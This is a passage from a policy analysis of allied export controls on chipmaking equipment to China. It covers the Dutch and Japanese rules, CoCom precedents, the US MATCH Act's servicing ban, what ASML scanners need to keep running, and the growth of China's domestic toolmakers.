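- **April 2025.** Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, more deposition and cleaning machines, software for correcting mask patterns, and equipment that raises a listed scanner's output by 1% or more.
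- **November 2025.** The European Union put part of the Dutch list, including the best immersion scanners, on its own list of dual-use goods. The older scanners and the output upgrades stayed under national control, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025).

The Dutch government said it would judge each application under the 2024 change on its merits, "so this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). ASML expected no effect on its finances and said the change would "harmonize" the way it obtained licences (ABC News, *The Dutch government is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*).

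The Dutch government can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that keeps a common list of sensitive items. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state add goods on grounds of public security, and the Dutch minister has used that power repeatedly. The government can also act quickly; the 2024 order took effect the day after publication. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the pending American bill, says that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control such goods, which is wrong at least for the Netherlands.

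Coordination has also become faster. The Netherlands took about eleven months to follow the American rules of October 2022, but only four to introduce new controls after the American package of December 2024. If the allies decide to restrict the bonding machines for taller memory stacks, the Netherlands could therefore control exports from Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, within months.

### The three regimes compared

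The rules differ most on what happens inside an advanced Chinese fab. The allied entries on fabs, servicing and components come from McGuire's comparison, with details from the Dutch and Japanese rules.

| Restriction | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered country-wide | Listed tools for advanced chips | Listed tools to any buyer outside the EU, case by case | 23 kinds of tool, with individual permission for China |
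| Extra limits on advanced Chinese fabs | All American tools, however simple | Some advanced tools | Some advanced tools |
| Servicing | US persons may not support advanced fabs | Mostly free, but listed software, know-how and output upgrades need a licence | Mostly free, but software for listed tools needs a licence |
| Components | Parts specially designed for listed tools, and supplies to most Chinese toolmakers | Parts specially designed for listed tools | Parts specially designed for listed tools |
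| Legal powers | Reach people, named buyers and many foreign-made goods | National orders and EU law, for exports from the Netherlands | Ministry ordinance under the foreign exchange law, with no control of re-exports |

The Dutch list includes two types of machine that the American country-wide list does not: scanners with an overlay of 1.50–2.40 nm, and deposition machines that coat holes 50 times as deep as they are wide. The United States restricts both only at certain fabs. But we can't infer from a licence requirement how often the Dutch government refuses a licence. In November 2025, more than a year after the Dutch extension, McGuire still counted some immersion scanners among the tools that China could buy.

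According to Lind and Mastanduno, none of the allies has an equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods. If a Dutch firm ships a machine from a plant outside the EU, the Dutch export rule does not cover it the way an American rule might.

### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose three countries make competing tools, and each earns 4 a year by selling them to a rival power. If all three stop, each loses that 4 but gains security worth 6, because the rival has nowhere else to go. If even one keeps selling, the rival still gets every tool it needs. Nobody gains any security, and the remaining sellers share the sales that the others gave up. Compared with having no ban at all, each country's result is:

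| What the other two do | Result if you ban | Result if you sell |
|---|---|---|
| Both ban | +2 | +8 |
| One bans, one sells | −4 | +2 |
| Both sell | −4 | 0 |

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by selling in every row, so all three sell and get 0, although a joint ban would give each of them 2.

If selling brought a fine of more than 6, banning would become the better choice in every row. The American rules on foreign-made goods could work like such a fine, although the United States has so far exempted the Netherlands and Japan from them.

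The example assumes that all three countries value security equally. If one of them values the security gain at 3 instead of 6, a joint ban leaves it with −1, and it will join only under pressure or in return for something else. Lind and Mastanduno's account of the allies is closer to this unequal case. The United States regards China as its main rival, and Japan has a territorial dispute with China, but the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese threat.

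Real tools also compete with each other less than those in the example. No American firm makes a scanner like ASML's, so the Dutch could stop EUV sales on their own in 2019 without losing the business to a competitor. The dilemma is stronger in etching, deposition and cleaning, where Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials or Lam Research.

### What China bought in the meantime

Even if every supplier eventually joins, the buyer can stock up while they negotiate. After the American rules, China had about nine months before the Japanese rules, about eleven before the Dutch ones, and 23 before the Netherlands required a licence for the older immersion scanners. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used the gap between announcements to stockpile scanners, chips and chemicals.

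The toolmakers' figures are consistent with this. Between 2022 and 2024, Chinese spending at the five leading firms rose by two-thirds, and China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales rose from about a quarter to 70%. China bought 90 of these scanners in 2024, enough for four and a half years at its earlier rate of 20 a year. By then it accounted for about 40% of the major toolmakers' revenue.

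ASML's dependence on China has since fallen. China accounted for 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025 according to CSIS, or nearly a third according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

Stockpiling would produce a surge followed by a decline, but other causes contributed. Toolmakers were filling a backlog of Chinese orders in 2023, and AI demand elsewhere has since increased ASML's total sales, which lowers China's share even if its orders hold steady. The surge also continued well after the first Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, so slow coordination in 2023 explains only part of it. Chinese fabs were also buying machines that all three governments still allowed, probably because they expected further restrictions.

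### CoCom and the Soviet gas pipeline

The United States has organised a technology embargo with its allies before. In 1949 it helped found the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, whose members came to include Japan and most of NATO. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and its members called it a gentlemen's agreement. But its decisions applied to all of them at once, so the Soviet Union did not get an interval like the one China had in 2023 before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect.

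CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States asked for them too, and it let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings that probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

The most notorious breach followed the incentives in the payoff table. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were breaking the rules by selling similar ones. The Japanese machines, together with controllers from Norway's Kongsberg, helped a Leningrad shipyard make submarine propellers quiet enough to evade NATO's sensors.

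The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to import Soviet gas, which Western European governments were supporting when Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The United States responded with sanctions on the Soviet Union, then extended them to European companies that used American technology. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, otherwise a close ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. President Ronald Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, presenting the decision as part of a new allied understanding on trade with the Soviet bloc, and the pipeline was built.

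Scholars disagree on how much CoCom achieved. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that it "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade.

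Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history. Control lists grow, and longer lists are harder to enforce. The target obtains much of the technology anyway. And enforcement sets the allies against one another. They expect the present controls to do worse than CoCom because the conditions are less favourable:

- The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
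- CoCom had regular meetings and common rules, but Washington now bargains with one government at a time.
- Soviet factories were bad at absorbing foreign technology, and Chinese firms are good at it.

These are strong reasons for doubt, but the present controls have some advantages over CoCom. CoCom tried to restrict goods that many companies made, from personal computers to machine tools. Only a handful of firms make advanced chipmaking tools, and ASML alone makes EUV scanners. A lithography scanner also stops working sooner without its maker's help than a milling machine does.

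The two sides disagree most about whether American pressure would eventually drive allied firms to stop using American technology. Lind and Mastanduno point to satellites. Under strict American export rules, foreign firms began to avoid American parts, and the US share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. McGuire considers avoiding American technology "effectively impossible" for chipmaking tools, because every tool contains chips made with it. He is probably right for the next few years. Over a longer period, a rule that covers a tool because of one chip inside it gives foreign firms a reason to look for alternatives.

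A formal successor to CoCom would remove the delay that lets buyers stockpile. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed one, which they call "CoCom's daughter". Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because it would force governments to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and a country such as South Korea might refuse.

### Dutch and Japanese objections

The Dutch government accepts that some controls are necessary. When it extended the rules in 2024, Reinette Klever, then trade minister, cited security and said the country's leading position brought "certain responsibilities". The government mainly objects to Washington making the decision. In November 2026 the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", in a statement that Stanciuc quotes. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated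 to". Both were responding to the American bill that would compel allies to match US controls. Dutch MPs have since warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, as The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Lost revenue is a weaker objection than it was two years ago. ASML reported record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, driven by demand for AI chips. If China accounted for 20% of that, sales there were about €2.3 billion, a large sum but less than half of the quarter's €5 billion net profit. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes a different commercial argument, that restrictions push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster.

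Both governments worry about Chinese retaliation. In July 2023, as the Japanese and Dutch rules were coming in, China announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Nordot, a Japanese news service, described the curbs as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) said they might also be related to the Dutch rules.

The Netherlands had a more painful experience with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. The Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, partly because of American pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule, according to CSIS. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule soon afterwards, when the Dutch had already drawn Chinese retaliation by supporting it.

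China has put heavier pressure on Japan, though not clearly because of Japan's chip controls. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on 40 Japanese entities, accusing them of contributing to "remilitarization" (ABC News, *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities*, 2026). In September it began requiring importers to pay deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit silicon films. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) traces the tension to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's suggestion that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China can thus hurt Japanese chip suppliers, and Tokyo has to expect that it might do so in a dispute over chipmaking tools. Japan has avoided naming China in its rules, and it balked when Washington asked it to restrict chipmaking chemicals.

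Inconsistent American policy makes these risks harder for the Dutch and Japanese governments to justify at home. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, and in late May it told American suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. An ally could therefore turn away Chinese orders for security reasons, only for the United States to trade its own controls for something else. CSIS adds that American tariffs and threats against a NATO ally have made closer cooperation unpopular, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who used to negotiate such agreements.

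### The American reply on lost sales

American officials and toolmakers, for their part, complain that allied firms took the business that American firms gave up. McGuire points out that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

According to the House Select Committee's figures, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold about $4.2 billion of equipment and services to already restricted buyers in 2024, at least $2.8 billion more than in 2022. American sales to such buyers fell by 56%, or about $1 billion, to $0.79 billion. As a rough estimate, then, at most a little over a third of the allied gain replaced earlier American sales. American companies may have lost more than $1 billion in sales, since their sales would probably have grown without the controls.

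Nearly $3 billion of the $4.2 billion went to ASML, whose scanners have no American competitor. The complaint that American firms lost business therefore applies mainly to Tokyo Electron. But ASML's sales do more to weaken the controls, because its scanners and servicing are harder for China to replace.

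## The MATCH Act and the dispute over servicing

Dutch and Japanese rules leave ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly free to repair machines in advanced Chinese fabs, work that American firms stopped doing in 2022. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end this. It would also ban all sales of immersion scanners to China and give allied governments a deadline to adopt the same controls.

### Which tools and fabs the bill covers

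Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers by name all immersion scanners, etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias, cryogenic etching machines (which chill the wafer to cut deep, straight holes) and cobalt deposition machines. It also covers all tools already under country-wide control and, unless officials exempt them, tools in a lower category that includes etching machines for DRAM capacitors.

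The bill also covers any other tool with American content, or with a chip presumed to come from American technology, if China cannot make enough comparable tools itself. Chinese supply is enough if it meets 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern. A Chinese tool is comparable if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the market leader's. Officials would have 60 days to draw up the list of covered tools and would review it every year.

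Current rules define a tool by what it can do, while the bill's general test is whether China can make it. That test suits the hedge argument much better. For example, the bill does not name the bonding machines that stack memory, but officials could add them without first deciding how much stacked memory matters to AI. Austria, home of the bonder maker EV Group, would then face the same deadline as the Netherlands and Japan. The drawback is that the test could also cover dry scanners and many other machines for ordinary chips.

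The bill would bar SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC and all Chinese toolmakers from receiving any tools, parts or servicing that the United States can claim jurisdiction over. It would also cover their affiliates and joint-venture partners, which would largely stop companies on the Entity List from getting around it through sister companies. Foreign companies' existing fabs in China would be exempt from the country-wide bans.

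### The 150 days and what follows

The Senate bill sets this timetable:

1. On enactment, the Commerce and State Departments start asking allied governments to adopt the same controls.
2. By day 60, they send Congress the list of tools and fabs.
3. By day 90, they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives they could offer.
4. By day 150, they apply the controls to American tools and certify, country by country, whether each ally has matched them.
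5. They may extend the deadline for allies once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agree. They must show that the ally is taking concrete steps and explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

If an ally does not follow, the Commerce Department must extend American control to that country's exports, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. This would end the exemption the Netherlands and Japan now have. The department could also restrict the essential components inside foreign machines. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, for instance, makes scanner light sources in California. Restricting their export would be easier than enforcing American control over a finished machine in the Netherlands.

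If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and the extension on 28 August. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, China could buy about 37 by the first date and a total of 59 by the second. The Dutch government could prevent these sales by refusing the licences it already requires.

### How the House and Senate versions differ

Two published descriptions of the House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act don't fit the bills as introduced. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the two versions identical in substance and different mainly in tone. *Lithography War*, by @lithos_graphein (2026), an engineer with 30 years in lithography, implies that only the Senate version would end servicing. The table compares the Senate bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of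 Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026).

| Provision | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | All | All |
| Other tools presumed covered | Three control categories | One control category |
| Chinese output that exempts a tool | "High volume" | 75% of demand |
| Condition for imposing US rules on an ally | The ally has not matched the controls | The same, and officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security |
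| Servicing | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The House and Senate bills define servicing in the same words, and both include remote help, software updates, training and troubleshooting. The Senate bill's extra certification would make it easier for a reluctant administration to delay, by arguing that talks were still going on. ChinaTalk expects the act to make the controls almost impossible for a president to undo, but the House bill would have bound presidents for only five years before expiring.

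Baumgartner then narrowed the House bill. Freifeld reported on 16 April that a new draft kept the country-wide ban on immersion scanners but dropped the one on cryogenic etching machines. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* describes the removal as somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept those machines from Chinese chipmakers. The draft still required a licence to service machines at covered facilities, according to *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking*, a market-news summary.

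The narrowing may explain the engineer's claim. Both original bills would have banned servicing immersion scanners anywhere in China, including at fabs that make 28 nm chips for cars. A requirement limited to covered facilities would spare many of those fabs, as the House Select Committee had suggested, but it would still apply to SMIC.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee approved several milder export-control bills unanimously and a whistleblower reward programme by 43 to 1.

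The sponsors then looked for a larger bill to attach theirs to. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing than a standalone bill. *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, cited several sources who said in July that senators would include the MATCH Act in a package of amendments to the defence bill. By late November, the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's version.

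Congress wants to finish the defence bill before the end of the year, but the MATCH Act may not stay in it. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the proposal is too broad and may be postponed to next year if Congress can't amend it in time. Gallego was giving his own forecast rather than reporting a decision by the negotiators. Banks, a Republican, had argued days earlier that the export-control measures in the defence bill must pass now, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

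If the act were delayed past early January, when the present Congress ends, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Gallego, however, expects enough support for further limits on chip technology, which suggests that a narrower bill would follow.

According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a senior European official said the White House answered the European Union's questions by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. ChinaTalk sees this as an advantage for the administration, since its negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had limited their options.

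### What an immersion scanner needs

ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to maintain and calibrate its machines. Some of this work is constant because a scanner drifts even when nothing breaks. Its lens warms and changes shape slightly during exposure, and its stages and sensors shift by fractions of a nanometre. Engineers regularly expose test wafers, measure focus and overlay, and correct the settings. They also keep the water under the lens free of bubbles and particles. More specialised maintenance is needed about every six months.

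The light source wears out on a more predictable schedule. An immersion scanner uses an excimer laser, which sends electrical discharges through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. The fluorine reacts with the inside of the chamber and the discharges erode its electrodes, so engineers refresh the gas often and eventually replace the chamber. These lasers fire about 6,000 pulses a second. If one fires for a quarter of the year:

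6,000 × 31.5 million seconds × 0.25 ≈ 47 billion pulses a year

A chamber typically lasts for tens of billions of pulses, so a busy scanner needs a new one roughly once a year.

| Part | Main suppliers | Why it needs attention | Possible substitute in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton of Japan | Gas and electrodes wear out | Beijing RSLaser |
| Stages, sensors and water-handling parts | ASML and its suppliers | Wear, contamination, random faults | Second-hand and unauthorised parts |
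| Lens | Zeiss | Slow damage from ultraviolet light | Lenses from other scanners |
| Software and calibration | ASML | Drift and faults that are hard to diagnose | Former ASML engineers |

Without ASML and its suppliers, the first serious problems would probably be worn-out light sources and poor overlay. Zeiss's lenses are the hardest part to copy, but they last the longest.

Poor overlay would affect advanced chips first. A scanner whose overlay error grew from 1.5 to 3 nm could still print many layers of a 28 nm chip, but it would spoil the narrow gaps that SMIC makes by multi-patterning. A machine could therefore keep running for years after it stopped being useful for AI chips.

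### How fast Chinese output would fall

Supporters of the bill expect a large effect but disagree about its speed. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, says that ending service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think the tools at China's most advanced fabs would all be inoperable within a year. CNAS says only that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running.

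ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese fabs would stop running if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. The two companies hire most of their field engineers in China, often through subcontractors, and the fabs could hire those engineers at higher salaries. The fabs would lack some specialists from the Netherlands, ASML's software support and the advice of its designers, but the local engineers already know the routine work.

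Parts are a bigger problem than service staff. ChinaTalk finds the bill vague on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers after ASML withdrew. The Senate text is clearer, at least for SMIC and the other covered companies. It prohibits exports to them of any item that the United States can bring under its rules, including foreign goods with any American content, and a modern laser system would almost certainly qualify. Enforcement is less certain, since ChinaTalk expects the administration to do only the minimum. If both suppliers stopped, the effect would depend largely on how many laser chambers Chinese fabs had stored and whether RSLaser could make reliable replacements.

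After American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in 2022, SMIC expanded its 7 nm production and introduced N+3. A fab can therefore keep running for several years after losing some of its suppliers' engineers. This is evidence against predictions of a general collapse within a year, but it is weaker evidence about lithography. Etching and deposition machines are easier to maintain than lithography scanners, and SMIC could also buy Japanese or Chinese ones, while it has no comparable replacement for an ASML scanner.

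@lithos_graphein estimates that 350 of ASML's immersion scanners are operating in China. SMIC needs only 10 to 48 of them, or at most about one in seven, for its planned advanced output in 2026.

Suppose the Chinese government gave SMIC priority for every machine and spare part. If half of the remaining scanners failed each year, the fleet would fall from 350 to 175, then 88, then 44, and SMIC would run short after about three years. If a fifth failed each year, SMIC would run short after about nine years. Both times would be shorter in practice, because memory makers also need scanners and not every machine is accurate enough for 7 nm.

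Stripping some scanners to repair others works well for parts that fail at random, such as sensors, but badly for laser chambers, which are also wearing out in the donor machines. China's output of advanced chips could therefore plausibly fall sharply within one to three years if the allies cut off both lasers and ASML's engineers and RSLaser cannot fill the gap. If lasers keep arriving, the decline would probably be much slower and would hit China's ordinary fabs first, as they gave up machines and parts to SMIC.

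### Whether withdrawal would help China copy the scanners

The most unusual objection comes from @lithos_graphein, who wants to keep China from making advanced chips but thinks the MATCH Act would help it make them. If ASML left, Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, would be free to service the 350 scanners, which are worth over $25 billion, and copy them part by part.

The engineer is more worried about the data that the scanners generate as they run, which even the fabs that own the machines can't see. ASML uses this data to improve each generation of scanners. A Chinese toolmaker with access to it could see how hundreds of machines behave in production, which it could not learn by taking one apart. The engineer thinks the toolmaker could then build the banned scanners itself, making export controls on them irrelevant.

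This argument also explains why ASML's presence holds Chinese rivals back. According to @lithos_graphein, Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs. Chipmakers prefer the machines they know, and a new supplier needs to run its machines on their production lines to find the faults. As long as SMIC can get ASML's scanners and service, it has little reason to let a Chinese firm experiment on its wafers, but it would have to if ASML left. The engineer therefore sees no need to hurry, and thinks the chips China makes with its present tools will become obsolete anyway.

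The point about incentives is persuasive. A fab that depends on ASML for service also risks losing it by opening up the machines or breaking into their software. But the forecast of an "irreversible catastrophe" goes too far. The Shenzhen laboratory has already stripped older ASML machines for parts, so the present arrangement doesn't prevent copying. Someone would also have to unlock and interpret data that the fabs can't read today. Even then, the data would show how well a lens performs, but not how to polish one to Zeiss's standard.

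In the CNAS commentary, by contrast, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that continued sales and service also help China become independent, because Chinese engineers learn from working on imported machines. The two arguments concern different kinds of knowledge. ASML's service work trains people to run and repair scanners, skills China would need to survive a withdrawal. A withdrawal would give Chinese toolmakers the customers, and perhaps the data, they need to build new scanners.

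ASML has repeatedly called the act a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmakers' progress, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a financial interest in opposing it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, close to its whole Chinese business. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10% of ASML's forecast revenue for 2028. If China still accounted for 20% of sales by then, ASML would keep about half of its business there.

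### Opposition in Europe and the threat of countermeasures

The Dutch government has gone from criticising the bill to campaigning against it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government had formally rejected the bill. A week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that he aimed to stop it from passing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged talks about it in Washington for 9 and 10 December.

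The European Commission supports the Dutch position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Some Dutch MPs want the European Union to protect ASML and other leading firms, but they have not settled on a measure. Japan has said much less in public, although the act would cover Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

Supporters of the bill think the allies would put up with it. CNAS points out that relations have already survived larger shocks, and ChinaTalk considers the dispute small beside American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO. ChinaTalk also argues that the dispute threatens only particular companies, whereas European governments believed their energy security was at stake in the 1982 quarrel over the Soviet gas pipeline. That argument may underestimate how much the Netherlands depends on one of those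 companies. Egan and Nie concede that Washington has a weak case for asking allies to give up Chinese revenue while American firms sell AI chips in China, and they want the United States to tighten its own chip controls too.

China has prepared a legal response. On 7 April, five days after Baumgartner introduced his bill, the State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to the Chinese state-media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). ASML could then face American penalties for servicing SMIC's scanners and Chinese penalties for refusing. ChinaTalk suggests that China could also restrict rare earths, which would hurt many companies outside chipmaking.

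### Leverage that may work only once

Chinese fabs depend on the allies to service their machines, which gives the allies some power over equipment China already owns. A ban on sales does not give them that power. If AI came to rely on a chip that Chinese fabs could make with their current scanners, the allies could still reduce production by withdrawing servicing, whatever the chip's design.

But withdrawal would lead China to start ending that dependence. Chinese fabs would hire ASML's local engineers, pay RSLaser to improve its lasers and allow domestic scanners onto their production lines. If a withdrawal halved China's advanced output for three years, and Chinese firms could then maintain the machines themselves, the allies would have prevented a year and a half's worth of production and could not make the same threat again.

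Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on when computing power matters most. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2030 has reason to use the leverage now, even if it leads to a stronger Chinese tool industry later, while someone who expects a competition lasting decades has more reason to save it. But the threat may lose much of its force in the meantime, because Chinese engineers keep learning and RSLaser keeps improving.

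The allies could also use only part of this leverage. They might deny specialist visits, software updates and new laser chambers to the fabs that make 7 nm chips, while ASML continued to service older Chinese fabs. SMIC would then lose accuracy where it needs it most, and many other chipmakers would still have a reason to keep Chinese toolmakers away from their scanners. SMIC could try to obtain parts and engineers from the older fabs, but ASML staff working there might notice. This selective approach would need the willing help of ASML and the Dutch government, which the MATCH Act's deadline makes harder to get.

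## China's own toolmakers

If ASML withdrew its engineers, Chinese fabs would have to rely more on Chinese toolmakers. The hedge argument assumes that these firms cannot replace the foreign machines in time. In 2025 they supplied about 35% of the tools installed in Chinese fabs, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). The share passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition but was only 25% in metrology (measuring wafers) and 18% in lithography, as Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* reported.

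Because a fab needs every kind of tool, China's independence depends less on the average than on the step that is hardest to replace.

### What the localisation rates measure

The 35% figure counts machines. By value, Chinese firms received only about 23% of what Chinese fabs spent on new tools in 2025, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean report on Chinese industry data. If both figures describe the same purchases, the average foreign tool cost 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one:

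(77 ÷ 65) ÷ (23 ÷ 35) ≈ 1.8

One reason is that the foreign tools include nearly all the advanced scanners. The share by value is also easier to compare with earlier years. CSIS calculated a share of 9.6% for 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%, so the share has grown by at least half in two years.

The 35% figure probably refers to tools installed during 2025, although the Korean report treats it as a share of all the machines in Chinese fabs, old and new. That reading is hard to believe because, even if half of all new tools were Chinese-made, the total number of machines would have had to grow by two-thirds in a year to lift the share from 25% to 35%.

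Measuring market share by number of machines also overstates the contribution of slow ones. Suppose a fab has four foreign etchers and replaces one with two Chinese machines that each work at half the speed. Chinese machines now make up 40% of its etchers but do only 25% of the etching.

Chinese toolmakers' shares of broad equipment categories can also obscure weaknesses in specific tools. CSET found that in 2024 Chinese firms had 11% of world sales of dry etching machines and 7% of deposition machines, but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which advanced chips need most. In lithography, their only significant share was 4% of the market for i-line scanners, which print older chips. They also lost market share in bonding machines between 2019 and 2024. A country-wide American control on bonders, which does not yet exist, would therefore affect a tool that China still has trouble making.

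CSIS found in 2024 that Chinese chipmaking tools were almost exclusively for older processes, though they were becoming more competitive there. Some have since moved toward more advanced processes. Bits&Chips reports that etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC have entered validation at TSMC for 5 nm production, but this is a trial, and TSMC may still decide not to buy them.

A machine assembled in China counts as Chinese in the statistics even if its pumps, lasers or sensors come from abroad. An earlier CSET study listed such components among the things China most needed in order to catch up. A ban on components could therefore slow production of a tool already counted as a domestic success.

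### Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier

Naura, based in Beijing, is China's largest toolmaker and sells furnaces and machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. Its revenue was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020, according to James. Those totals include sales of equipment for making solar cells and batteries, which industry sources told CSIS in 2024 brought in about 18% of Naura's revenue.

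AMEC, in Shanghai, is best known for plasma etching. By June 2026, more than 8,800 of its process chambers, the sealed vessels in which a machine treats wafers, were in use on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). AMEC's products have therefore had years of testing on real wafers in fabs, which no Chinese maker's immersion scanners have had.

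SiCarrier is much younger and has close links to Huawei. It showed about 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, metrology and testing. By September it reportedly had over 10 billion yuan of orders, although the United States had put it on the Entity List in December 2024. An article in the policy journal American Affairs describes Huawei's network and the older toolmakers as two camps that compete for state money and influence.

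The state has given these firms both capital and customers. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, and AMEC had an investment from the national chip fund as early as 2015. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has reportedly required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity at home. If that share is measured in machines rather than spending, and foreign tools still cost 1.8 times as much, a fab could comply by spending only 36% of its equipment budget on Chinese tools.

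YMTC, the flash-memory maker, wants Chinese suppliers to provide up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). Flash memory is a favourable case for Chinese toolmakers because manufacturers add storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes a lot of etching and deposition but little advanced lithography. YMTC still depends on foreign tools for its most advanced products, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

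Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown faster than their profits. In the first half of 2026, nine of the ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 14–49%, but their margins mostly did not improve (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Low margins won't necessarily stop companies that the state wants to succeed. Parts supply may limit them more. Toolmakers have record orders into 2027, but slow component deliveries could delay those orders (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*).

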